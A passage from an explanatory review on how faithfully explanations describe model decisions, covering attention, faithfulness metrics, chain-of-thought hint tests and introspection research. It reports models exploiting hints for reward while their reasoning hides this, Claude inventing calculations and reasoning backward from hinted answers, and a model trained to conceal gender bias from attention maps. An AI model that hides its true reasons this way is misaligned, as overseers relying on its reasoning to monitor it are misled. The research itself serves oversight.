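Next, they trained a complete second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than Jain and Wallace's task because one set of parameters had to work for every text. They still found adversaries that classified as accurately as the originals, though the adversaries' attention weights differed less from the originals' than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

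Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that scores each word separately from the words around it, to test which set helped it most. The figures are F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
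| Weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the most on these tasks, and the adversary's helped much less, except on a task about types of anemia, where the two did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that attention had learned something real about which words matter. That seems right, but the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, so it doesn't establish that the original network's predictions depended on the same words.

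The adversaries are the best evidence against attention in this exchange, because they make the same predictions as the original model with different heat-maps. Under the model assumption, this shows that attention is unfaithful. But an adversary may reason differently from the original, in which case both heat-maps could be accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone looking to attention for a single faithful account of a model should hesitate, but that attention may still provide a plausible explanation, and that researchers can test how good it is for a particular model.

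Jain and Wallace's main warning still held after this exchange, since nobody showed that a high attention weight alone proves a word was responsible for the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews also support the warning.

| Method of scoring words | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
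|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked, but LIME did better on both tests of faithfulness. Attention still did far better than chance. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to assign minimal attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. A user who trusted the heat-map would have thought the model was unbiased.

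Researchers still use attention, but often with more care. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats it as a partial explanation and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a language model uses a word it was told not to use. The model's attention to the forbidden word was almost the same whether or not it followed the instruction, and the paper warns that attention weights don't directly indicate which information a model uses.

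### A unicorn, or a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expect other explanation methods to fare as attention did. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such an input will find one. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it unproductive to keep proving that methods fall short of one. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. They leave it to the field to propose a measure.

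Rudin starts from almost the same premise but demands transparent models for important decisions instead. A measure of average faithfulness would not meet that demand, because a refused applicant could not use it to tell whether their own explanation is accurate. That would require a measure of faithfulness for single inputs, which is one of the things Jacovi and Goldberg ask for.

Their argument that strict faithfulness is out of reach probably holds for a readable account of the whole reasoning process, but not for a narrow claim about it. The counterfactual explanation about €16,000 less debt, for example, omits nearly everything about the network but may be exactly true. Readers therefore need to know what an explanation claims before they can judge it.

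### Measures that disagree

Explanations are often ambiguous. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a highlighted phrase could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

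Suppose a review contains two clear sentences of praise, and a model gives a 0.90 probability that the review is positive. One rationale consists of one whole sentence, and another consists of half of each sentence.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole sentence | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Half of each sentence | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

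The whole sentence does better on sufficiency because it is clear praise by itself, but the two halves do better on comprehensiveness because removing them spoils both sentences. The two measures also disagreed in DeYoung and colleagues' results, where gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues show that a third measure, called infidelity, can disagree with both. It applies to feature attributions. Researchers alter the input in many ways, use the attribution scores to predict how much the output will change, and average

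(predicted change − actual change)².

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model's behavior" is an incomplete requirement that people have to complete for each use. They don't think these measures reflect rival ideas of faithfulness or errors in measuring one quantity. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. The official interpretation of the rules suggests finding the principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average of those who just passed or of all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed comparing the applicant with one approved reference profile instead. Their procedure divides the difference between the two scores among groups of factors and reports the groups with the largest shares. A lender that adopts it should be able to explain why that profile is the right comparison.

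This is a sensible way to choose among tests of a model's outputs, but Shanklin and colleagues compare only tests of that kind. Such tests would give the same result for any two networks whose outputs match on every input, however differently the networks work inside. That result may be enough for a refused applicant, but a researcher looking for the mechanism would have to intervene inside the network.

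Measures of faithfulness also disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that four language models wrote for a set of commonsense questions. The tests gave different verdicts on 36 to 54 percent of the items, depending on the model. The average was 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found much better agreement, with correlations of at least 0.67 between three measures. But all three scored the effect of the same intervention, which made agreement more likely. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Sun judges that no single measure is likely to be enough for all tasks.

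### Language models and the three assumptions

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that the three assumptions do not hold for language models that explain their own answers.

One objection to the model assumption is that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next, so one run can't settle whether two models make the same predictions. An objection to the prediction assumption is that removing a comma can change a model's answer. Two prompts that look alike to a person may not be similar inputs for the model. Asking for an explanation can also lower accuracy, so the test may change what it is supposed to measure.

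They argue that the linearity assumption fails because a language model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. Models sometimes still predict a review's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment. Deleting words can also make a model refuse to answer, but a refusal doesn't show that the words were important.

Researchers can deal with much of the randomness by repeating each test many times, or by comparing probabilities instead of single answers. They can also measure how much harmless changes of wording affect a model, and discount effects of that size. The problem with deleting words is harder to fix because the result is ambiguous. Suppose a model attributes its answer to the word "wonderful" but gives the same answer without it. Its explanation may have been false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. Or the model may have relied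 on the word when it was there and reached the same answer another way when it was gone, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to study what people can do with explanations as well as whether the explanations are faithful. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Planting the reasons

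Lyu and colleagues describe a circular problem in checking whether a test of faithfulness works. Researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, but if they could tell these apart, they wouldn't need the test. One way to avoid this is to build a model whose reasons researchers know because they built them in.

Lyu and colleagues describe how to test an explanation method using a collection of reviews. They assign the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. If a model trained on these reviews does better than chance on new ones prepared the same way, it must be using the articles. An explanation method that highlights "superb" instead has failed, even if the highlight looks sensible.

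*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) adapts the idea to explanations written in sentences by editing what a language model has learned. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", it creates one version of the model in which the capital is Berlin and another in which it is London. Both versions should answer no. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, and a good test should distinguish the two cases. Researchers had previously used random scores as examples of unfaithful attributions, but random text isn't a believable explanation.

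*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models to produce faulty chains of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. One model learned from examples that had meaningless filler in place of the reasoning, so that it would learn to work out the answer without writing down any steps. Another model learned to write out its reasoning even though the correct answer was already in the prompt. Any test of chains of thought should detect both faults.

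Such experiments can discredit a method more easily than they can confirm that it works. A rule about articles is far simpler than most of what a network learns, and a method that finds it may miss subtler influences. The planting can also be imperfect, for instance if an edited model keeps some trace of the fact that Paris is the capital.

The bank could still learn something from this approach by training a copy of its network on records in which the postcode alone decides who gets a loan, then applying its explanation method to the copy. If the method didn't report the postcode for the copy, the auditor would have no reason to be reassured when it didn't report the postcode for the real network. If it did, the bank could try harder cases, such as a postcode that matters only for applicants with high debts.

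## Do language models' own explanations describe their decisions?

Suppose the bank now lets a language model decide on loans. The model refuses an applicant and writes "Your debt is too high for your income." Because the same model makes the decision and explains it, the explanation could draw on whatever led to the refusal. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some think such sentences do explain the decision, though imperfectly, while others consider them plausible stories, which a model can write because its training text contains many reasons that people have given.

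The dispute covers both self-explanations, which usually follow the answer, and chains of thought, which come before it and can help cause it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes whether an explanation reflects what drove a decision from whether the decision depends on the explanation. A decision can depend on a chain of thought that does not reflect what drove the decision. For example, an applicant's postcode might make a model write "this level of debt is worrying", and that sentence might then make it refuse the applicant. The chain of thought would have helped cause the refusal but would omit the postcode.

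Lanham and colleagues tested the second property on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, so the answers depend on the chain of thought much more in some tasks than in others.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

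Early evidence against chains of thought as accurate descriptions of models' decisions comes from Turpin and colleagues, who added biases to prompts in 2023. For example, the positions of the answers in the worked examples might follow a pattern, or a supposed expert might favor one answer. Young reports that these biases systematically influenced the models' answers and that the chains of thought never mentioned them.

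Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought by rewarding good results. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the answer changes to B, the hint caused the change, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint has omitted part of the reason for the answer. In such cases, the hint appeared in 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. The chains that left it out were longer than those that included it, so a chain's length doesn't show that it is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure of the hints only modestly before the gains leveled off. When training led a model to exploit hints to earn more reward, its chains of thought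 mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of those answers in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not a fixed property of reasoning models. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

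These percentages depend on the method of classification, so small differences between models mean little. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that suggest a user's opinion, agreement between methods was hardly better than chance in some comparisons.

Young also counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the chain. The keyword count may also include chains that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

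Another weakness of hint tests is that they count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score even if it couldn't tell which ones had influenced it. Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

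Barez, Wu and colleagues state the strongest conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Under Gilpin and colleagues' definition, the title is right about any chain of thought that omits a factor people would need to anticipate the model's answers, because such a chain is easy to read but incomplete. The hint tests are good evidence that these omissions are common, but they don't show that the reasons a chain does give are false or that the chain is useless for monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that chains of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful.

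### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses the attribution graphs described earlier to compare what a model wrote with what researchers found inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum while a parallel path computes its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

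Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without examples to imitate. If so, nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they report a plausible cause for their own behavior. However, this result concerns an explanation given after the answer. If Claude had written out the column addition before answering, those steps might have produced the sum.

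Chains of thought also misdescribed Claude's computation in other ways. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features did include the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no evidence of one. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backward to find steps that led to the hinted number. The missing calculation is the weaker finding, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. The backward reasoning is more troubling because the researchers could see it happen. Someone reading only the chain of thought would not have known that Claude started from the hinted answer.

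### Predicting one answer from the explanation of another

The best evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that hint tests will stop working as hints stop influencing models' answers. In their view, someone who has read a faithful explanation of one answer should be better at guessing the model's answers in similar cases, and they propose testing for that instead.

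In one of their tasks, a language model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will answer for the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Both times it sees the first patient and the first answer. The measure is

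normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, its errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate. Dividing by the initial error rate makes cases with different starting accuracies comparable. For example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives a gain of 0.30.

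Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on health, business and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

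The gain varied widely by subject, at 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall from 100 percent comes from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove. For Qwen3-32B, randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8 percent, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6 percent.

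Roughly 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. One came from GPT-5.2, which was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question.

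The stated principle can't explain both answers, but a preference for sparing women would. Each model answered each question only once, though, so chance may have played a part. The example is also not a typical error. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were misleading more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more often if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, and are not mainly hiding social bias.

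### Whether prediction shows faithfulness

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible information about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
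|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs. The advantage is real but small, since about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model uninvolved in the decision.

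The comparison also doesn't quite test what an outsider could know. The other model was explaining its own identical answer and had not studied the model whose behavior the predictor was trying to guess. An outsider who had read thousands of that model's past answers might have helped the predictor as much as the model's self-explanations did, or more.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar mixture for chains of thought. They asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages and had a predictor guess each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Seeing the chain of thought for the first question raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. An explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points, less than a statement of which sentence had most influenced the answer (10 to 17 points). But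 much of the benefit remained when the predictor used one model's chain of thought to guess a different model's answers. For Llama 3, the gain fell from 24.0 points to 18.2. Some of the benefit must therefore come from information about the passage, which any model's chain of thought might contain.

Even a large gain would not prove faithfulness. Suppose the bank's language model decides by postcode, and applicants from the postcodes it refuses also tend to have high debts. The explanation "Your debt is too high" would then help an observer predict many of its decisions, even though the model ignored debt. Comparing applicants with the same postcode but different debts would show that the explanation is wrong, but a test drawn from real records may contain few such pairs. Surrogate models have the same problem, and Mayne and colleagues compare their measure to the way LIME fits a surrogate.

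The addition case shows that an explanation can be highly consistent without being faithful. The schoolbook method predicts Claude's answer to every sum that Claude gets right, but Claude does not add that way. The schoolbook account and the accurate one might differ only in the mistakes they predict. For 36 + 59, forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, whereas a rough estimate that is off by ten could give either 85 or 105.

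Cheah and colleagues report that Parcalabescu and Frank raised this objection more generally, arguing that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. This seems true of normalized simulatability gain too, though a refused applicant may need only consistency.

A model can also explain its answer by naming a change that would reverse it, which is easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. Each model labeled a text, edited it slightly to change its own label, and then labeled the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This may reflect skill with language more than self-knowledge, since replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a film review would change almost any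 model's verdict. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations looked better because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with evidence that people had marked. However, they described the models less accurately, since the edits changed the models' own labels less reliably.

### Putting internal activity into words

If a model's outputs can't show whether its explanations describe its decisions, researchers can try to find its reasons in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. In some scenarios, models reported that something was present and correctly named it. What a model writes about itself can therefore depend on its internal state, but this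 doesn't establish that its everyday explanations do.

Another approach is to train a second model to explain the first model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. In their example, a model plays the game Taboo, in which it must lead a user to the word "tree" without using the word. The oracle named both the goal and the secret word from that model's activations. But activations also carry information about the text that produced them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as someone who had read the prompt could, which makes the oracle's performance hard to interpret.

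Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together as a natural language autoencoder. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. A reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

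This score rewards informative descriptions even when they are false. If a text refers to a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighboring words and check them by other means. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In another case, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because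 it shows that the content described affects what the model writes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behavior. They built a system that looks for surprising responses and reruns each prompt with small edits to find the cause. In one example, a short program returned a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't really the maximum, and these names had misled the model. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts.

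The researchers then gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

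The result is more striking because Karvonen and Ong had helped develop two of the three tools. But the same kinds of tools had been useful for finding behaviors deliberately trained into models, perhaps because such training leaves obvious traces. The predictor could also only read activations, not alter them. Altering them can test a cause directly, though in this experiment that would have come close to looking up the answer.

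### Training models to report their influences

Perhaps models explain themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Cheah and colleagues reward a model for mentioning what influenced its answer and leaving out what didn't. They insert a word or phrase into a question, such as "secretly" in a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word might change the model's answer from Jordan wanting to be helpful to Jordan wanting to take the credit. The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

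The measure of success is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions that insertion. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. A model that mentions 40 of those 50, and 10 of the 50 that made no difference, has a correlation of 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion scores zero, so the measure avoids the weakness of the hint tests. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions the models had not trained on.

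The training worked less well for other kinds of influence. Training Llama 3.1 on random words helped a little with statements of a user's opinion, but not the other way round, and Qwen 3 showed no such transfer. Cheah and colleagues also tried teaching the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still didn't mention the influences they could now identify. So when an explanation omits an influence, that doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

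In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability experiments. One task was to predict how an answer would change after activation patching, and another was to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each model's predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

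| Model making the prediction | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted Qwen. Li and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own workings. A third task, describing what internal features respond to, complicates this inference. The older Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0 out of 100 to its 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' activations. Much of a model's advantage in describing its own features seems to come from the format of its activations, which is similar in closely related models.

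Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted these effects on the other as well as the other did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, in a study by Song and colleagues, models likewise predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than that of other models.

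The conflict with Li and colleagues' findings may come from the difference in tasks. To predict what Qwen will answer once a hint is gone, Qwen can answer the question itself, while Llama has to guess what a different model would choose. This gives Qwen an advantage that doesn't require insight into how it reached its answer. If there is a similar shortcut for predicting whether renaming a program's inputs will prevent an error, it is less obvious.

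Training on prompt edits generalized to prompts from a different source and to hint tests, which the training had not included. Earlier methods had generalized poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite one by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points on hints but by only 2 on more general questions. Their own method succeeded with yes-or-no predictions, but the results were mixed when they trained models to write open explanations. These explanations helped weaker predictors and misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The result for open explanations matters more to the bank, because that is the kind an applicant reads.

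### What would settle the matter

Researchers could largely test a single claim with existing methods, such as the claim that the bank's language model refused a loan because of the applicant's debt. They would record the model's explanation, then rerun the application many times with less debt and the same postcode, and many times with the same debt and a different postcode. If only the change of postcode altered the decision, the explanation would be false. If only the reduction in debt altered it, the explanation would have identified a real influence, but the model might have cited debt just because a loan officer would. To rule that out, researchers would have to find where the model represents the debt, alter that representation, and see whether the decision and the stated reason changed together. If the model reversed its decision but still cited the old debt, its explanation would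 have come from something other than the representation that changed the decision.

Researchers need two tests to check whether a chain of thought describes how a model reached its answer. The first is to rewrite a sentence in the chain, such as one about debt, and let the model continue, which shows whether the answer depends on that sentence. The second is to vary facts that the chain never mentions, because a chain can fully determine the answer and still omit what influenced the chain itself.

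Testing whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself requires a fairer comparison than most studies have made. An outside predictor should train on exactly the same evidence about the model as the model itself does, and the task should be one that the model can't solve just by answering the question again. If models consistently outperformed outside predictors in such tests across many kinds of behavior, that would be strong evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to this design, and its result was negative, but it covered only two small models.

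The behavioral part of this work has become cheap, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars. It is harder to study causes that nobody can cleanly remove from a prompt, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for such suspicions in its model Claude Mythos 5. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedged most of its findings because there was no known answer to check them against.

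## Do explanations help people predict, check and decide?

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge an explanation by what it helps people do. Páez and other pragmatists think this is its purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude people's performance from tests of faithfulness, because it can improve for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Gilpin and colleagues treat an explanation's help with prediction as evidence of its completeness, and Rudin expects people to find a transparent model easier to criticize and correct than a black box. Experiments with people can test several of these claims, but the results depend heavily on the task participants are given.

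### Real tasks, simplified tasks and stand-ins

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

- application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do the real task, as when loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations;
- human-grounded evaluation, in which people do a simpler task that keeps the essential part of the real one;
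- functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no people and measures a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of terms in a weighted sum.

Testing an explanation on the real task gives the strongest evidence because it directly shows whether the explanation serves its purpose. But recruiting doctors or loan officers is slow and expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reported in 2021 that researchers who study language-processing models rarely do it. Formal stand-ins for these tests are cheap, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also accept stand-ins when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

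Most of the evidence comes from simplified tasks. Researchers can show people two explanations and ask which is better, but this only measures people's impressions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, so researchers can check whether they are right. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and say how the input would have to change to alter it.

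### Feeling that one understands

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected both impressions and predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 answers about models that either classified film reviews as positive or negative or predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's behavior and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an edited input, first without an explanation of its output for the original input and then with one. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

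The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the students' accuracy, which started at about 63 percent for reviews and 71 percent for records. The first two columns of figures group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Personal records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
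| Anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes, the most similar typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary, a series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's on personal records and the prototypes' on edited inputs. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance. The experiment was also small, so it may have missed some real effects. The prototype result mildly supports Rudin, because a prototype model reaches its output using the similarities it displays. However, the prototypes did not help with new inputs.

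In one failure, a model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's label became negative. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as a condition for the positive label, but this did not show students what would happen without that word. Only 7 of 13 answers about the edited version were correct.

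Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME and the combined explanations received the highest ratings, although the combined ones did not clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the accuracy of students' predictions. Ratings and accuracy may still be linked, but high ratings alone, like those given to the rationalizing *Frogger* robot, are weak evidence that people understand a system.

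### Visible workings and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested transparent models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of apartment features. The versions used either two features or eight, and showed either the coefficients or only the inputs and the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

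The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Most of them guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate; a comparison group had no model. People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though they would have done better by copying the model.

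The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured

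weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

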